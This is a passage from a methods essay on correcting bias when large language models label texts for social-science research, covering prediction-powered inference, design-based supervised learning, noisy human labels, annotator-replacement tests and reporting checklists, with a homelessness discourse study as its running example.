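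Smaller samples are even less informative. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar and wrongly labeled 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs as similar. The 95% interval for its false-positive rate is 1% to 9%, so an observed prevalence of 5% could mean that about 4.5% of pairs are similar or that none are. When the observed prevalence was below the estimated false-positive rate, the researchers set the corrected prevalence to zero.

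Researchers can't correct an estimate when the model tags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations in which a model checking automated transaction agents flagged no problems. The same could easily happen with a category like "racist".

The correction can also make comparisons worse if error rates differ between groups. Suppose 2.5% of texts oppose a shelter both on Reddit and in council speeches, and recall is 0.59 in both places. If the false-positive rate f is 10% on Reddit and 4% in the speeches, the model tags 11.2% of Reddit posts and 5.4% of speeches. Correcting both figures with the average f of 7% gives 8.1% for Reddit and −3.1% for the speeches, which widens the gap from about 6 points to about 11 when the true gap is zero. This could happen in practice, since the zero-shot vote over-tagged this category much more on Reddit than overall.

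Researchers can estimate r and f separately for each group, but the intervals get wider. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) did this for two arms of an experiment on language models, and the interval for the corrected difference ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points.

Error rates from one set of texts can be applied to another only if r and f are the same in both, a condition Dell and Rambachan call measurement stability. Outcome stability instead requires the share of true cases among tagged texts, and the share among untagged texts, to be the same in both sets. In the zero-shot results, 19% of tagged texts and 1.2% of untagged texts were true cases. If the model tags 9.6% of texts in a new city, assuming outcome stability gives a prevalence of 0.096 × 0.19 + 0.904 × 0.012, or 2.9%, while assuming measurement stability gives 5.0%.

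The more plausible assumption depends on why the new city differs. If a proposed shelter has provoked real opposition there, a larger share of tagged posts will be true cases, so outcome stability fails. If people there ask more rhetorical questions about housing, f may be higher, in which case measurement stability fails.

### Correcting with a random sample

A researcher can avoid both assumptions by having people code a random sample of the texts under study. For a simple random sample, the corrected estimate is

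prevalence = model's prevalence in all texts + average of (human label − model label) in the sample

Suppose a model tags 8.3% of 50,000 texts. In a random sample of 1,000 of them, the model tags 80 and the coders tag 28, so the model's rate is 5.2 percentage points higher than the coders'. Subtracting 5.2 points from 8.3% gives a corrected estimate of 3.1%.

This is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed for averages and regressions in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). Its confidence intervals are valid without any assumptions about the model. Dell and Rambachan reach the same formula by treating human labels as data that are missing for most texts. They mainly assume that coded and uncoded texts don't differ systematically once the researcher accounts for known characteristics, such as the platform. Selecting the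 texts to code at random guarantees this.

Dell and Rambachan also explain why agreement among several models can't replace the human sample. Models have similar designs and training data, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and a vote of six models may be wrong in the same direction as each model alone.

Design-based supervised learning (DSL), proposed by Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, applies the idea to regressions in which the label is the outcome, such as whether a post opposes a shelter. It gives every text a corrected value:

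corrected value = g + (R / s) × (Y − g)

Here g is a prediction of the human label, based on the model's label and other information about the text. Y is the human label, R is 1 if people coded the text and 0 if they didn't, and s is the text's chance of being selected for coding. The researcher must know s, which must be above zero for every text. The researcher also splits the texts into parts and predicts the human labels in each part with g fitted only on the other parts, so that g isn't fitted to the same labels used to measure its errors.

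Suppose one text in 50 goes to the coders and g is 0.19 for a tagged text. If nobody codes the text, its value stays at 0.19. If the coders confirm the tag, its value is 0.19 + 50 × 0.81 = 40.7, and if they reject it, 0.19 − 50 × 0.19 = −9.3. These values aren't meaningful for a single text, but their average is right, so the researcher can use them in a regression in place of human labels.

In one simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also estimated prevalence on tasks from Ziems and colleagues, using zero-shot labels from Google's FLAN-UL2 and 100 human labels. The table gives bias and typical error (root mean squared error) in percentage points, averaged over each task's categories.

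| Task | Model accuracy | Bias without correction | Error, human labels only | Error, DSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 77.6% | 9.0 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotion | 70.3% | 2.0 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Empathy | 39.8% | 24.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Hate speech | 35.9% | 9.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

DSL reduced the bias to 0.1 points or less on all four tasks, even where the model was usually wrong. But inaccurate labels added almost no information beyond the 100 human labels. On the emotion task, the uncorrected labels had a smaller typical error than DSL (2.9 points against 3.2), but their 95% intervals contained the true value only 67% of the time.

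With this kind of correction, the choice between zero-shot and few-shot prompting mainly affects precision, because the human sample removes the bias either way. Egami and colleagues used GPT-3's labels to study which legislators propose bills about the economy. Compared with using human labels alone, DSL reduced the typical error by 14% with zero-shot labels and by 31% with five-shot labels.

### Why rare categories gain so little

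Dell and Rambachan give a formula for how many human labels the combined data are worth when estimating prevalence:

effective sample size = n × N / (n + (N − n) × (1 − ρ²))

Here n is the number of human labels, N is the total number of texts, and ρ is the correlation between human and model labels. The table applies the formula to 1,000 human labels in a corpus of 50,000 texts. The first row shows an invented category that covers half the texts, with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%. The other rows use the counts from the homelessness study.

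| Category and prompt | Correlation | 1,000 human labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Common category | 0.80 | about 2,680 |
| Not in my backyard, no examples | 0.30 | about 1,100 |
| Not in my backyard, five examples | 0.35 | about 1,140 |

For "not in my backyard", labels from six models for 50,000 texts are worth about as much as 100 more human labels. Adding examples to the prompt is worth about 40 more. A researcher who only needs the prevalence of such a category could reasonably skip the models and label a few more texts by hand.

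These figures assume that the estimate gives the model's labels the best possible weight. The simple formula for a random sample gives them full weight. For "not in my backyard", that would make the interval wider than with human labels alone, by about 70% with no examples in the prompt and about 40% with five. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by multiplying the model's labels by a weight that is estimated from the data and can fall to zero if the labels are useless. In DSL, g has a similar effect, since it can be as low as 0.19 for a tagged text.

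Weighting cannot make up for a lack of positive texts. The prevalence of "racist" in the homelessness study was 0.3%, so a random sample of 1,000 texts would contain about three positive texts, too few for the usual confidence intervals to be reliable.

### When the human labels are wrong

All these corrections treat the human labels as correct, which is a problem for contested categories. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, simulated studies of 50,000 texts in which two error-prone coders labelled a random 10%. The true regression coefficient was 1. With the coders' combined labels, DSL's estimates were at least 0.4 too low, and its 95% intervals never contained the true value. Combining labels didn't help enough because the coders tended to make mistakes on the same difficult texts.

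Estimates of prevalence were much better, with an average bias of less than one point, but their 95% intervals contained the true value only 43% to 82% of the time.

Chew and Williams propose having an expert review a random subset of the coded texts. The expert's labels are used to correct the coders' labels, which are then used to correct the model's. The expert should see more of the texts the coders disagreed on, but also some they agreed on, because coders can make the same mistake. In a test on about 116,000 Wikipedia comments, some of them personal attacks, this method had a typical error of 0.083, compared with 0.098 for estimates based only on the expert-reviewed texts. It offered almost no benefit in the hardest simulation, where the coders and the model were least reliable.

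The simulated category covered about 43% of texts, so the results don't show how the method would work for a rare category. The corrected estimate reflects the expert's view of what belongs in the category.

### How models and prompts change conclusions

Most researchers don't correct their estimates. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested how often this leads to wrong conclusions. They collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science and had 18 models label the texts with 199 prompts, producing 13 million labels. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each, they ran the same regression on human labels and on model labels and compared the conclusions at the 5% significance level.

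| Labels from | False effect | Missed effect | Reversed effect | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random guessing | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The first column covers hypotheses for which the human labels showed no significant effect, and the next two cover hypotheses for which they showed one. The overall risk weights the two groups equally.

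GPT-4o missed far fewer real effects than the smallest Llama model, but it produced false ones just as often. Random guessing produced fewer false effects than any of the models, probably because random errors are equally common in every group, while a model may make more mistakes on one party's language than on another's. A more accurate model still has this problem unless its errors are also spread more evenly across groups.

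A researcher who wanted a particular result could easily get it by trying different models and prompts. For 94% of hypotheses with no effect in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant effect. With only the seven best models, the figure was 70%. These figures are a poor measure of the models' accuracy because they partly reflect the number of attempts. With a 5% false alarm rate, 35 independent tests would produce at least one false effect 83% of the time. The figures are still a good reason to publish every combination tried.

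Examples in the prompt had little effect on the risk of a wrong conclusion. Zero-shot prompts were slightly riskier than few-shot ones, but the difference accounted for only 0.1% of the explained variation. This is weak evidence that examples don't matter, because only 21 of the 199 prompts contained any. The analysis also adjusted for F1, which would hide any benefit that examples bring by making labels more accurate.

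Baumann and colleagues also removed texts on which the human coders disagreed, so the risk could differ for contested categories. Some of the "false" effects may be real effects that the human labels were too few to detect.

They then compared 21 ways of using human labels to reduce the risk:

- Mixing human and model labels without a correction produced false effects 30% to 38% of the time.
- Using 100 human labels alone reduced this to about 10%.
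- Confidence-driven inference reached the intended 5% with 100 human labels. It has people code more of the texts that the model probably got wrong, then corrects for the uneven sampling.
- DSL also greatly reduced false effects. But like confidence-driven inference, it missed more real ones, by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mixture.
- Using 1,000 human labels alone gave the lowest overall risk, about 20%.

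The last result seems to conflict with Egami and colleagues' finding that DSL is more precise than human labels alone. This is probably because the datasets were small. None had more than 10,000 texts, and in some the 1,000 human labels covered up to 70% of them, so model labels could add little. In a corpus of 50,000 texts, corrected model labels should be more useful, at least for common categories.

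### Testing whether a model can replace a coder

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test for deciding whether to use a model instead of human coders. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen texts. The researcher then sets aside one coder at a time and checks whether the model or that coder agrees more with the other coders. If coder A answers "no" while B and C answer "yes", a model that answers "yes" scores 1 on that text and A scores 0.

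The model beats coder A if a paired t-test shows that

share of texts where the model scores at least as high as A > share where A scores at least as high as the model − ε

The allowance ε favours the model because human labels cost more. The model passes if it beats at least half of the coders after correcting for multiple tests. At least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues tried, and adding examples to the prompt generally improved results.

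For rare categories, a useless model can pass the basic test. In the homelessness study, a model that never labeled anything "racist" would do worse than a given coder only on the three texts that all three coders tagged. It would do better on every text that only that coder tagged, and 42 texts were tagged by only one of the three coders. On all the others, the model and the coder would tie. With an ε of 0.1, the model would easily beat all three coders. Calderon and colleagues suggest a modified version of the test for unbalanced labels.

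*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) offers a version that doesn't require the same people to label every text. It replaces one human label per text with the model's and measures how much agreement falls, using Krippendorff's alpha. By default, disagreement (1 − alpha) may rise by at most 10%. The model that never answers "racist" would fail, because disagreement would rise from 0.81 to about 0.91, above the limit of 0.89.

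Omar and colleagues recommend their test only when alpha, a measure of human agreement, is at least 0.2. In the homelessness study, pooled kappa, which is nearly the same as alpha here, was close to that minimum for "racist", "not in my backyard" and "solutions". Matching people who barely agree with one another isn't evidence that a model's labels are good.

Baumann and colleagues found that a model can pass the original test and still lead a study to wrong conclusions. The test averages over all texts, so it can miss errors concentrated on one platform or in one party's speeches. It is more useful for deciding whether a model could serve as one of several coders than for deciding whether its labels are good enough to compare groups.

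### Deciding category by category

One prompt or method need not serve a whole codebook. For each category, a researcher can follow these steps:

1. **Check whether people agree.** If kappa between coders is below about 0.2, rewrite the definition and have them code new texts. If they keep confusing two categories and the research question doesn't depend on the difference, merge them.
2. **Count the positive texts.** Measuring recall to within 10 points takes about 100. If random sampling can't supply them, oversample likely positives with known probabilities. If there are still too few, leave the final decision on each text to human coders.
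3. **Compare the prompts.** Use texts set aside for this purpose, and calculate recall and the false-positive rate for each group in the study. Keep the zero-shot prompt unless examples clearly raise the correlation with human labels or make error rates more equal between groups.
4. **Correct the estimate.** Label the corpus with the chosen prompt and correct the result with a separate random sample. If the interval is no narrower than with human labels alone, report the human estimate.

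The cut-offs are rules of thumb, and a study of small differences needs stricter ones.

"Provide a fact or claim" is a common category, applying to 83.4% of the human-labelled texts about homelessness. Without examples, the six-model vote tagged only 62.7% of texts, so it found at most 75% of the factual claims. With examples, it tagged 76.3%, so its recall could be as high as 91%, and adding examples is a sensible choice for the vote. Gemini 2.5 Pro's prevalence estimate was less than two points from the human figure with either prompt, so the zero-shot prompt is a reasonable default for that model unless examples improve accuracy on individual texts. Human labels for 300 random texts would be enough to estimate prevalence to within about four points, and adding corrected model labels could narrow that margin.

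"Solutions" also has plenty of positives, but the coders often disagreed about it. The category covers 69% of texts if one coder's vote is enough, 40% if two are required and 12% if all three are. The researcher has to clarify the definition first, because changing the prompt can't settle which figure is right. A clearer rule might require a text to name a plan or service and state what it does or would do. Coders can then apply the new rule independently to about 200 new texts. If they agree much more often, the researcher can put the rule in the zero-shot prompt and test borderline examples. If they don't, the researcher could report all three figures or have an expert review some of the texts.

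The "racist" category is rare, so there are too few positive examples to choose between prompts. People should make the final decisions, but a model can help them find candidates. Suppose a corpus of 50,000 texts contains 150 racist ones, and a model finds 60% of them with a false-positive rate of 1%. The model tags about 590 texts, and coders read all of these to confirm the 90 that are racist.

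The coders also read a random 1,000 of the texts the model left untagged, to estimate how many it missed. If they find none, the 95% interval for the number missed is 0 to about 190, and the estimate for the whole corpus is between 90 and 280 racist texts. Reading 1,590 texts chosen at random from the whole corpus instead would find about five racist ones, giving an interval of roughly 70 to 370. Because the original coders rarely agreed about racism, several people should read each candidate.

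### What to report

Dell and Rambachan include a checklist for studies that use AI-generated data. Combined with the advice of Baumann and colleagues and McLaren and colleagues, it suggests that a study should publish:

- the definition of each category, including any changes made after seeing results;
- how the researchers chose the texts for human coding, with each text's chance of selection;
- the coders' training, their separate votes, and the rule that turned votes into labels;
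- the exact model versions, settings, prompts and examples, including combinations that the researchers tried and rejected;
- the number of unreadable answers and how the researchers handled them;
- true and false positives and negatives for each category, broken down by every group that the study compares;
- the uncorrected, corrected and human-only estimates, with confidence intervals;
- the main result under other reasonable models and prompts;
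- the model's original answers, so that others can check the analysis after the company withdraws the model.
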